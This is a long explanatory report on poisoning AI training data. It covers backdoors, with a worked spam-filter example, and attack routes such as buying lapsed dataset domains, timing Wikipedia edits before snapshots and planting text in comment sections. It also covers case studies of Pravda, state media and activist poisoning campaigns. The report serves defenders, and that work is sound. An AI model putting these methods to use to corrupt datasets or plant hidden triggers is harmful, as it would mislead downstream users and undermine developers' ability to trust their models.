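# Data poisoning: how AI training data is corrupted before a model is released, and how to guard against it

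## What data poisoning is

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data an AI model learns from. An attacker adds, alters or removes training data so that the finished model performs worse, makes a particular mistake, or has a hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. The corruption happens before anyone uses the model, and often before its developer starts training it.

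Data poisoning is possible because a training program extracts a machine learning model's rules from examples, whereas a programmer writes the rules of ordinary software. According to US government guidance of May 2025, posted by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), whoever can manipulate the data can therefore manipulate the system's logic. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) describes how Google's engineers found in 2016 that neural networks would let them shrink the code of Google Translate from 500,000 lines to 500 and get better translations. Shared code libraries and numbers learned from server farms full of text now did the rest of the work. A reviewer could read all 500 lines and still miss a fault that came from the text.

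### How data becomes a model

The developer of a large language model starts by collecting text, such as crawled web pages, books, computer code and licensed archives. Software then removes duplicates, broken pages and material the developer does not want, and splits the rest into tokens, the units a language model works with. Each token is about three quarters of an English word.

Then comes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model at this point is a huge set of adjustable numbers, its weights. For each stretch of text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program compares that forecast with the token that really follows and adjusts the weights slightly, so that the real token would have scored higher. Over N training items x₁ to x_N, the program is looking for weights θ that make the average error small:

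(1/N) × [ℓ(θ, x₁) + ℓ(θ, x₂) + … + ℓ(θ, x_N)]

Here ℓ is the loss, which is large when the model predicts an item badly. The formula doesn't include who wrote an item or why, so a forged document counts as much as a genuine one of the same length. If an attacker supplied m of the N items, the poison rate is m/N.

A pretrained model continues text and does little else. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent, using example conversations, people's ratings of competing answers, and tasks that earn a reward when the model completes them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining and post-training as a sequence of three algorithms. The first turns a corpus into a model, the second updates that model with labelled data, and the third updates it again with ranked outputs. Each algorithm takes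 in its own data, so each gives an attacker a separate chance to poison the model. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. At release, the developer either publishes the weights for anyone to download or keeps them and sells access.

Some systems continue training after release. Detectors that monitor industrial plants for cyberattacks often retrain on data from the running plant because normal readings drift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of a faulty sensor during retraining can train such a detector to miss the real attack later.

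Weaknesses of this kind, which enter before the algorithm has learned anything, can be called "left of algorithm", after the military phrase "left of launch". On a timeline that runs from left to right, the launch of a missile is, as an Atlantic Council paper puts it, "simply the last link in a complex chain of events", and an opponent can disrupt any of the earlier links. Chatham House's *The Destabilizing Danger of Cyberattacks on Missile Systems* (2019) describes a case similar to data poisoning, in which President George W. Bush asked the US military and intelligence services to infiltrate the supply chain of North Korea's missiles. For a model, the earlier links are the websites, crawlers, people who label examples, hosts of shared datasets and cleaning scripts.

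The analogy is loose in two places. "Left of launch" is where the defender strikes, whereas "left of algorithm" is where the attacker does. A missile also launches only once, while a model goes through several rounds of learning, so post-training data can be left of its own stage but well to the right of pretraining. The analogy still holds in that someone who inspects only the final stage can miss earlier tampering. A January 2022 article from the U.S. Naval Institute pointed out that an attack on a military system can succeed even when the algorithm and its users are all working properly. Because the attack works through the machine's normal operation, there is no faulty line of code to patch.

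### Three aims

The standard vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current classification from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published in March 2025. It sorts attacks on machine learning by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. Poisoning covers attacks on the training stage, and the classification distinguishes three aims an attacker can pursue by corrupting data.

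Availability poisoning degrades a model's overall performance until the model is no longer worth using. The crudest version is label flipping, where the attacker submits examples with wrong labels. This requires no knowledge of the model, but the attacker may need to corrupt a large share of the training set. Availability poisoning is also the easiest kind of poisoning to notice, because a developer who tracks accuracy on ordinary tests will see it fall.

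In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to make a specific error on a few chosen inputs and behave normally on everything else. Lohn imagines a data collector who relabels a picture of a fighter jet as "passenger jet"; a model trained on that picture will tend to make the same mistake with that jet. Anyone who checks the labels can catch this, so researchers have mostly studied the clean-label setting, where the attacker has no control over the labels and every label is correct. In one demonstration that Lohn describes, researchers made barely visible changes to pictures of frogs, left them labelled as frogs, and produced a model that mistook planes for frogs. The clean-label setting is realistic because companies that train malware detectors collect files that anyone can submit and label them with antivirus tools, so an attacker can choose a file but not its label. Vassilev and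 colleagues also describe attacks that target every input sharing certain features, using a number of poisoned samples proportional to the size of that group.

The third aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a patch in the corner of an image, a phrase, a topic, or a physical object such as a pair of sunglasses worn in front of a face-recognition camera. Unlike a targeted attacker, who must choose the victims in advance, an attacker with a backdoor can add the trigger to inputs that did not exist during training. In the NIST classification for predictive systems, backdoors are the only attacks that require control of both some training data and some of the data that the finished model receives. With language models, the attacker may not have to supply the trigger, because if it is a topic or a situation, ordinary users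 will include it in their inputs without knowing.

### Why a backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy intact

A toy spam filter shows how data poisoning works. The filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total is above zero. Its training set has 10,000 messages, half of them spam. An attacker adds 50 more that read like spam but are labeled "legitimate", and all of them contain a mark that appears nowhere else in the data. The poison rate is about 0.5%.

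Without the mark, the training data would contain fifty spam-like messages labelled "legitimate" and 5,000 similar ones labelled "spam". No setting of the weights can fit both groups, and because the correctly labelled examples outnumber the forged ones a hundred to one, the filter would barely change.

With the mark, the conflict goes away. The training program can keep the ordinary words as they were and fit the 50 forged messages by giving the mark a large negative weight. Only messages that contain the mark have any influence on that weight, because in all the others it is multiplied by zero. Those messages are the attacker's 50, and they all push the same way. After training, typical scores might look like this:

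| Message | Score from its words | Score from the mark | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | +3 | 0 | +3 | Blocked |
| Ordinary letter | −3 | 0 | −3 | Delivered |
| Spam with the mark | +3 | −8 | −5 | Delivered |

The developer then tests the filter on 2,000 fresh messages. None contains the mark, so the mark's weight doesn't affect their scores, and the filter does about as well as one trained on clean data. The clean training examples don't contain the mark either, so training didn't correct the false lesson. The attack success rate, which is the share of triggered tests in which the attacker's behaviour appears, would reveal the problem, but the developer would have to know the mark to measure it directly.

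The attack in this toy example would fail if 500 ordinary spam messages happened to carry the same mark and were correctly labeled as spam. They would outnumber the forged messages ten to one, and the mark would, if anything, become a sign of spam.

A neural network has no separate slot for each word, and its weights interact, so the separation is less clean than in the table, but the outcome is similar. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, describe backdoors as targeted misbehaviour that preserves accuracy on clean inputs. The difficulty also has a theoretical basis. Vassilev and colleagues report that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. In the toy training set, "messages with this mark are legitimate" is true, and it is as valid a pattern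 as any the filter was meant to find.

### What poisoning is not

People use "poisoning" loosely for several neighbouring problems, and the defences differ enough that the borders are worth drawing.

Prompt injection is the attack most often confused with data poisoning. The attacker plants instructions in something a finished model will process, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the effect ends when the planted text is removed, whereas a poisoned model carries the effect in its weights into every later conversation. Villa and colleagues make the same distinction, between attacks on the learning phase and attacks on the inference phase, when the trained model is answering queries.

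Manipulated search results are harder to classify. Many assistants look things up before they answer, so an attacker who alters the page or database they consult can alter the answer. A July 2026 memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) counted this as data poisoning, defining the term to include "upstream knowledge repositories" as well as training datasets. That makes sense for users, who may never see the original manipulation in either case. NIST's narrower usage works better for someone guarding a training set, because a developer can fix later answers by correcting a bad search source, but correcting a bad training document does not change a model that has already learned from it. The same page can still cause both problems, since a false article that an assistant retrieves today may be included in the next crawl for pretraining.

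An attacker can also alter a model's weights directly, without changing the training data. NIST calls this model poisoning. It is a particular worry when many parties train one model together, each sending in its own updates, and when developers build on weights that someone else has supplied. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) also treats poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints as separate routes into AI agents that write software. A person who downloads a poisoned model will find it much harder than the attacker to tell which route was used. Lohn points out that a supplier can train a model on malicious data and publish a clean dataset beside it, and the person downloading would struggle to tell.

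Training data is also full of honest mistakes, prejudices and jokes, and models pick them up. Li and colleagues class the resulting false statements as mainly a reliability problem, because there is no attacker, and Vassilev and colleagues leave accidental flaws out of their classification altogether. Another kind of accident, called contamination, occurs when test questions leak into the training data and make the model's scores too high. The entry on *Data Poisoning* in an online reference work distinguishes contamination from poisoning by intent, with contamination being the more accidental. Intent is a reasonable basis for a definition, but inspecting a document doesn't reveal it. A mislabelled jet looks the same whether the labeller was tired or working for a foreign government. The pattern of errors sometimes reveals an attack, because careless errors tend to scatter, while the 50 forged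 messages in the toy example all erred in the same direction.

### From spam filters to the open web

Data poisoning is older than the current generation of AI. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008 researchers filled spam with words common in legitimate email, so that a filter trained on it began to block real letters. In 2012 researchers attacked support vector machines, then a standard type of classifier, by calculating which poisoned points would raise the classifier's error the most. All of these attacks aimed at general damage. Gu and colleagues introduced the backdoor in 2017 with BadNets. They added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the resulting classifier assigned any image with the patch to the class they had picked. How an outsider would get access to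 the training set remained a fair question until 2023, when developers were training on data gathered from the open web and researchers showed that someone with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets in use. In at least one setting, an attacker also needs only a small amount of poisoned data. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, cites a joint study by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 documents were enough to put a backdoor into a large language model.

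## Finding where outsiders can reach the data

An outsider can poison a dataset only by getting material into it, so protecting a dataset starts with listing all its sources. For each source, the person responsible needs to know who can write to it, when the developer copies it, and what checks the material goes through afterwards. Timing matters as much as access, because a false sentence in an online encyclopedia will stay in the developer's copy unless an editor removes it before the copy is made.

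*Securing data in the AI supply chain*, an Atlantic Council issue brief (Sherman, 2025), provides a starting inventory of seven components: training data, testing data, models, model architectures, model weights, application programming interfaces (APIs) and software development kits (SDKs). The last two are code that carries data into and out of a model. Sherman criticizes policymakers for focusing on one component at a time, first the quantity of training data and lately the weights, and neglecting the others. Poisoning mainly concerns training data, but testing data matters too, because someone who can alter the tests can hide the damage. Sherman left out AI agents for simplicity, so a developer who trains on records of agents' work needs to add them to the inventory.

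Sherman also suggests questions to ask about a supplier. Suppose a university website hosts a public collection of datasets. Even if the university has a good reputation, a user would still need to ask whether it made the datasets or hosts them for other people, whether outsiders can upload whatever they like, and who controls the additions.

For the sources that developers commonly use, the answers might look like this:

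| Source | Who can write to it | When copying happens | Checks that may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Site owners, and anyone they allow to post | At each crawl, often monthly | Text extraction, language and quality filters |
| List of links | Whoever owns each linked site that day | Each time someone downloads the set | Comparison with a stored fingerprint, if one exists |
| Editable encyclopedia | Almost anyone, until an editor steps in | On a regular schedule | Volunteer review |
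| Hired annotators | The workers and their managers | As each batch arrives | Spot checks, comparison between workers |
| User feedback | Any user, including one with many accounts | Whenever the developer retrains | Abuse detection, sampling |
| Machine-generated data | Whoever influenced the generating model or its source text | When the model generates it | Automatic filters |
| Insiders | Anyone with write access to the stored data | Any time before training ends | Access logs, signed versions |

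### Links whose owners can change

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original sites. LAION-5B, a well-known example, has five billion entries, and its images would fill several hundred terabytes. Publishing only the list avoids storage costs and some privacy and copyright problems. But the list stays the same even when the sites change owners. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, somebody else can register it and decide what appears at the old addresses.

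Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured this gap in ten datasets. They called the attack split-view poisoning, because the dataset's keeper saw one image at an address and later downloaders receive another. In 2022 they checked what share of each dataset's images were on lapsed domains. It was 0.29% in LAION-2B-en, which was then new, and 6.48% in PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010. Only some lapsed domains were on sale at ordinary prices, but at 2023 prices, $60 a year or less would have bought control of at least 0.01% of each dataset.

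Older lists are more exposed, but new ones are also at risk. When Carlini and colleagues checked the COYO-700M dataset on the day it came out, someone with $1,000 could already have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images. This was possible because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect the links, and some domains had lapsed in the meantime.

This weakness matters mainly if people still download the datasets from the original addresses. To check, the team bought six lapsed domains for each dataset, answered every image request with a "not found" error, and logged who sent each request. They counted a visitor as a downloader only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that a malicious owner could have tampered with.

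Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already carried out this attack, by searching for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. In Conceptual Captions 3M, where they had the original images, the only domain that met both conditions belonged to a speculator who was showing an advertisement in place of every image. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, but they lacked the original images and inspected only a few thousand of the roughly four million domains with altered images. These results are decent evidence that nobody had mounted a large attack by 2022, but weak evidence about small ones, and they don't cover the years since.

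The team contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of the original images that downloaders can compare with the files they receive. The researchers also added a checking option to the download tool that had made about three quarters of the requests they logged.

A strict fingerprint check can discard much of a dataset. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. Resizing an image or saving it in another format breaks the match, so many of the rejected images are harmless. The maintainers of LAION-400M made fingerprints optional for this reason, and three datasets that appeared after the paper's first release had none. A developer who inherits such a dataset therefore needs to ask whether fingerprints exist and whether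 the person who downloaded it turned the check on. Even then, a match proves only that the copy agrees with the source. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* points out that it doesn't cover changes made before publication.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, describes attacks on web-scale datasets as "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical". It advises assuming that any large dataset may contain hostile content.

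### Encyclopedias copied on a schedule

Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl its live pages and instead publishes a snapshot of the whole encyclopedia twice a month. Volunteers undo most vandalism, often within minutes, but later corrections don't change a snapshot. A bad edit that is live when its page is copied therefore stays in every dataset built from that snapshot. Carlini and colleagues used the term "frontrunning poisoning" for deliberately timing a malicious edit so that the snapshot includes it.

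Without editing any pages, the researchers estimated how often the attack could succeed. Public records of earlier snapshots showed that articles were copied in a regular order, so an outsider could usually predict to within about half an hour when a given article would be copied. The researchers then examined 18 months of edits to see how quickly volunteers reverted them. Around 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the original edit. From these findings, they estimated that malicious edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles could end up in a snapshot.

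People often repeat that figure without its conditions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and its American, British and New Zealand partners warned that malicious actors could poison "as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia". The calculation assumes one attempt on every article, with no blocked accounts and no limits on editing. Carlini and colleagues expected such blocks and limits to keep any attacker well below 6.5%. The figure makes more sense as the chance that a single well-timed edit gets through. That chance is still worrying, because an attacker targeting one topic needs to poison only a few articles.

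Of 35 other Wikipedia language editions the team examined, 22 were more exposed than the English one, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller editions were often more exposed because they take less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable. Multilingual datasets also tend to rely on Wikipedia more heavily than English ones do.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two remedies. They calculated that if Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, about 89.5% of them would be safe from a briefly visible edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold back each snapshot and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Holding it for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Neither remedy would stop a subtle edit that volunteers never notice. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia,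 acknowledged the weakness, but the agencies still listed it as a risk in May 2025, so developers shouldn't assume it has been fixed. Developers can get some of the same protection on their own by comparing a snapshot with a later one and setting aside passages that quickly disappeared.

### The open web

A general web crawl has no editors like Wikipedia's and no trusted original to compare against. Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose free archive supplies many training sets, copies about two billion pages a month. The pages come from a very large number of owners. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 33.6 million registered domains for a crawl that ran from 2 to 18 June. It also lists 479 million addresses, more than a fifth of the pages, that no earlier crawl had visited, so a developer has no earlier copy to compare them with.

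Hostile material probably enters these archives even when nobody is targeting AI. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) audited four commercially deployed models from three companies and found 2,029 malicious domains that appeared in the output of all four. *Scam2Prompt* infers that any comprehensive crawl will encounter such sites. The overlap between companies makes that plausible, but an outsider can't confirm it without seeing the training data.

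Carlini and colleagues suggested trusting web content only if it appears on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. This works better against someone who buys domains than against someone who posts on other people's pages, because one person can leave the same claim under hundreds of articles without owning any of the sites.

### A worked estimate for comment sections

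In July 2026, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of the web is open to this kind of posting and how much of the posted text would reach a training set. Their method multiplies three probabilities, each of which depends on the step before:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives curation)

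For the first factor they scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl archive and found comment sections on 3.4%.

The second factor required planted text, which the team simulated. They replaced the existing comments in stored copies of the pages with test passages averaging 37.5 words, then ran a standard program that extracts the readable text from a web page and discards menus and other clutter. The program kept 71.9% of the test comments. The team posted nothing to real websites. To confirm that a posted comment shows up in a crawler's copy, they used private copies of blog software on their own machines.

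For the third factor they applied the filters from Dolma 3, an openly documented training corpus. Rules about length, repetition and similar features passed 28.8% of the pages. A language check passed 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left after that. Together:

0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055

The whole estimate is then:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13% of crawled pages

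Curation accounts for most of the loss after the first step, but the planted text caused little of it. When Graf and colleagues left the genuine comments in place, only 7.2% of pages survived, compared with 5.5% with the test passages. The filters mostly rejected poor pages, so a planted comment on a good page had a fair chance of staying.

Graf and colleagues compare their result for comment sections, 0.13% of crawled pages, with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The percentages are not directly comparable, because Dolma 3 is a finished corpus and filters have already removed much of the crawl. Comment sections appear to expose about twice as much data as Wikipedia, the source of concern in earlier research, and putting both figures on the same basis would probably make the comment figure larger.

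Other considerations lower the estimate. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments had a form that accepted posts without an account. Counting only those pages brings the estimate to roughly 0.03%, assuming they survive the filters at the same rate as the rest. A saved page also doesn't show whether the live site blocks automated posting or has a moderator who deletes spam. The 0.13% is the share that is exposed, and no real attacker would reach all of it.

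The estimate covers only what text gets into the dataset. Graf and colleagues examined separately, by training small models, whether a model would learn anything from that text. The estimate is also based on a single pipeline, Dolma 3, and commercial developers may crawl different pages and apply different private filters.

The formula is more useful to a defender than the answer, because a developer can measure each factor on its own data. The formula also makes remedies easy to compare. If a developer strips reader comments during text extraction, the second factor falls towards zero, and the number of sites with open comment forms hardly matters. However, this also removes the honest discussion in those comments.

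### Why advertisements failed as a route

Online advertisements seem unlikely to reach training data through Common Crawl, even though a stranger can pay to appear on thousands of pages whose owners never see the advertisement beforehand. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because an automated auction fills a slot when a reader's browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl saves the page without running them.

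Some crawlers run the scripts, so the team loaded 10,000 of the pages in a full browser. Most slots then filled, but 75.9% of the advertising units sat in frames whose contents the browser keeps separate from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% left readable text, but all of it was either topic suggestions that Google had generated or stray code, and an advertiser controls neither.

This protection is a side effect of how advertising networks isolate their ads, and it could disappear if the networks changed their methods. Graf and colleagues also left out sponsored articles and ads that publishers place themselves. Those can be ordinary text on the page, so a developer should treat them as part of the site.

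### Annotators, users, generated text and insiders

Researchers could measure how exposed the open web is because anyone can inspect it. Outsiders can't inspect a company's annotators, feedback queue or staff, so assessing their exposure relies more on reasoning than on measurement.

Annotators write to the dataset as part of their job, so they don't need to buy a domain or time an edit. Their reach depends on how many people reuse the work. Thousands of researchers reuse datasets like ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million hand-labelled images that Lohn described in 2021 as the dominant source of high-resolution training images. A common safeguard is to give the same item to several workers and compare their answers. This should catch a lone saboteur more easily than a group that has agreed on its answers. It also helps less when workers rate which of two replies is better, because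 honest people disagree about that.

Even more people can add to user feedback. If a developer trains on ratings or conversations from its product, anyone with an account can contribute, and someone with many accounts can contribute many times. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise developers to repeat their verification whenever they introduce new data or user feedback, and to hold that data to the same security standards as the original training set. The map should also record how much one account can add between training rounds.

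Outsiders can also reach machine-generated data, because the generating model learned from other people's text and often starts from more of it. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini on pages that contained simulated poison. Only 1.2% of the passages designed to make a model produce gibberish survived the rewriting, compared with 65.3% of plain claims that one company or product was better than its rival. Rewriting therefore removes text that looks strange but keeps much of what is merely false. NCSC-NZ's guidance, revised in March 2026, advises developers to prefer real data over generated data because of bias, but doing so also shortens the chain of sources they have to trace.

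Insiders can change the data after all the filters have run. Lohn expected spies, hackers and disgruntled employees to try this, and noted that almost a thousand people had contributed to the shared tools of Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models. Few of them would work for the developers who relied on those tools. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners make whoever acquires the data responsible for guarding against insiders from the moment it arrives. For each dataset, the map should show the last check before training and everyone who can change the files after it.

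## Who has tried it, and what is known to have worked

Evidence that a dataset can be poisoned doesn't show that anyone has poisoned it. To assess a claim that someone has poisoned a model, we need to know how far the attacker's material got: whether the attacker published it, whether a crawler or dataset builder collected it, whether a developer trained a model on it, and whether a released model behaved differently because of it.

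Evidence gets scarcer at each step from publishing the material to changing a model. Anyone can check what a website publishes and search Common Crawl to see what it collected. Commercial developers rarely disclose their training sets, so outsiders have to infer their contents from what a model can reproduce. Showing that the material changed a model requires a comparison, ideally between one copy trained with it and one without. At minimum, the tester has to switch off web search so that a bad answer can't come from a page the model has just retrieved.

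For the best-known recent cases, the public evidence reaches about this far:

| Case | Published | Collected | Used in training | Changed a released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites | Yes | Yes, about 40,000 English pages by November 2025 | In doubt | Not shown |
| Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation | Yes | Yes, nearly 10,000 pages from one site | No sign in the one model tested | Not shown |
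| RT, the Russian state broadcaster | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least one article | Not shown |
| Chinese state-coordinated media | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Poison Fountain, an activist campaign | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nightshade, a tool for artists | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

RT and the Chinese media write for human readers, and nobody has shown that they publish to alter AI models. The table includes them because they show how state-backed text can affect a model once it is in the training set.

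### The Pravda network

CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts more than 15 million articles on 88 Pravda websites in 47 languages. The network copies all its articles from Russian state outlets, government sites and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing.

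Several groups of researchers think the Pravda network is aimed at language models. The American Sunlight Project called the tactic "LLM grooming", and *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), judges that the network is "almost certainly intended" to shape the models' answers. The most direct statement of such an aim comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that he told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that the idea was circulating in Moscow, but it isn't evidence of what Pravda's operators intend, and propagandists have a reason to exaggerate their reach to the officials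 who fund them.

The Pravda network's pages have reached the archives that developers use. DFRLab found 37 of the network's English-language articles in Common Crawl in November 2024, and roughly 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in a single monthly crawl of two billion pages, they would make up 0.002% of it. Their share is higher on obscure topics, where Pravda may supply much of the available text. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) also documented links to the network on Wikipedia, which many developers copy.

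Developers can filter the archive's data before training a model on it, and at least one has used such filters against Pravda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a data pipeline that excludes domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network's. For most other models, the public doesn't know whether the developer filtered out the network's domains.

DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weight model from Meta that has had no post-training, by giving it the opening sentence of a known article and checking whether it produced the rest. The test was no use for the Pravda network, because most of its articles were published after the model's training data ends in December 2023. The model did reproduce, almost word for word, a January 2023 RT article that promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times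 during the year. The model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a Doppelgänger site, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.

A successful completion is strong evidence that a text, or a copy of it, was in the training data. A failed one is weaker evidence that the text was absent, because models mostly memorise text that is repeated many times in that data. Neither result is much evidence of what the model will tell a user, because a model can recite an RT article when given its first line and still answer, when asked, that the story is false.

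Secondhand accounts tend to blur these distinctions. Breaking Defense's July 2026 opinion article *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing* lists material from Pravda, RT and a Chinese operation called Glassbridge, and states that a major model "reproduced this content nearly verbatim". Nobody had been able to run the test for Pravda. DFRLab also blurs them when it announces that training data "has already been compromised". The RT article and a Chinese state broadcaster's press release, both of which the model recited, support that claim. The Glassbridge pages that DFRLab spot-checked don't, because all of them had reached Common Crawl without their text. Like the advertisements that Graf and colleagues looked for, the text appears only when a browser runs the page's scripts.

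### What the chatbot audits measure

Most of the public alarm about Pravda comes from tests of chatbots' answers. In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez of the company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Other researchers have since got very different numbers.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots with 13 prompts, repeated several times from two countries on a single day in April 2025. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. The paper criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for choosing obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

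The largest audit, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (December 2026), put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions drawn from Kremlin propaganda aligned with Kremlin narratives, and the share was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. A smaller test that summer had similar results. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), carried out with NewsGuard, six chatbots debunked false stories from Russia, China and Iran about three-quarters of the time. The stories went unchallenged less often in the chatbots' answers than on the first page of ordinary search results.

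The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that two models repeated contested or false Kremlin-aligned claims in about 70% of their answers. GDI had deliberately picked topics with little or no mainstream coverage, a gap researchers call a data void. Alyukov and colleagues had seen the same pattern on a small scale. Nearly all of the 34 citations of Pravda sites they found came in reply to narrow questions that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. The choice of questions probably explains much of the spread between 5% and 70%, so it helps to know how the testers chose them when interpreting any of these percentages.

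None of the audits shows that Pravda poisoned a model. Chatbots with web search can repeat a claim because they have just retrieved it, which is the separate problem of manipulated search results. A citation is a sign of retrieval, not evidence of what was in the training data. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, against 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The share didn't rise as the election approached, and the researchers attributed the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages.

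The low failure rates are some evidence that Pravda did not strongly change these models. If it had, direct questions about the stories it promotes most should have produced more failures than Greene and Shapiro found. This isn't conclusive, because a good search result can hide a false claim stored in a model's weights.

Alyukov and colleagues present data voids and grooming as rival explanations and favour data voids, partly because successful grooming would make Pravda citations appear across all kinds of prompts. They also argue that Pravda is probably not exploiting gaps on purpose, because it copies pro-Kremlin posts whether or not Western media cover the subject. The two explanations seem less opposed than the paper suggests. Where reliable pages on a topic are scarce, a search engine returns propaganda, but the training data on that topic is also mostly propaganda, so a groomed model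 would fail on the same niche questions. Testers could distinguish the two by turning search off and putting the questions to models trained before and after the material appeared. Alyukov and colleagues, who call their study preliminary, used ordinary web interfaces and did not attempt this.

### State media in the training data

The best public evidence that state-backed text has changed released models concerns China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models describe China's institutions and leaders more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English.

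A difference between languages could have other causes, since people who write in Chinese may hold different views or censor themselves. So the team also looked for the media's own phrasing in training data. They compared short runs of words in the Chinese documents of CulturaX, an open training set, with scripted news articles and with articles from an official Communist Party study app. A companion page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, reports that 1.64% of the documents counted as matches, about forty-one times the share that comes from Chinese Wikipedia. That is also hundreds of times Pravda's share of a monthly crawl, although the Chinese figure covers documents in only one language.

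Models have memorised some of this text. When Solomon Messing, one of the study's co-authors, repeated the memorisation tests on current models, they completed state-media phrases substantially more often than the models of 2023 and 2024 had. The team wrote in Good Authority that none of its studies could settle the matter alone, and that the case rests on all of them together. That is fair, but the case is still stronger than any made about Pravda.

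Ordinary state news doesn't count as poisoning, defined as a deliberate attack on a model. But Waight and colleagues conclude that states now have more incentive to use their control of the media to shape what models say.

### Activists and artists

Poison Fountain appeared in January 2026. Its organisers ask website owners to feed corrupted material to AI companies' crawlers, and their stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." They cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and they think it is too late for regulation because the technology has already spread. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) relays a report in *The Register*, whose anonymous source said that the material is code with logic errors and that the group's members work for major American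 AI companies.

The claims about the campaign's membership and scale both come from that source. Landymore noted in the week after the launch that nobody yet knew how many sites would take part, or whether AI companies could easily filter the material out. The campaign's aim also counts against it, because general damage, or availability poisoning, is the easiest kind for a developer to notice. If the members really are insiders, they are using a method better suited to outsiders, since an employee with write access to a training set would hardly need other people's websites.

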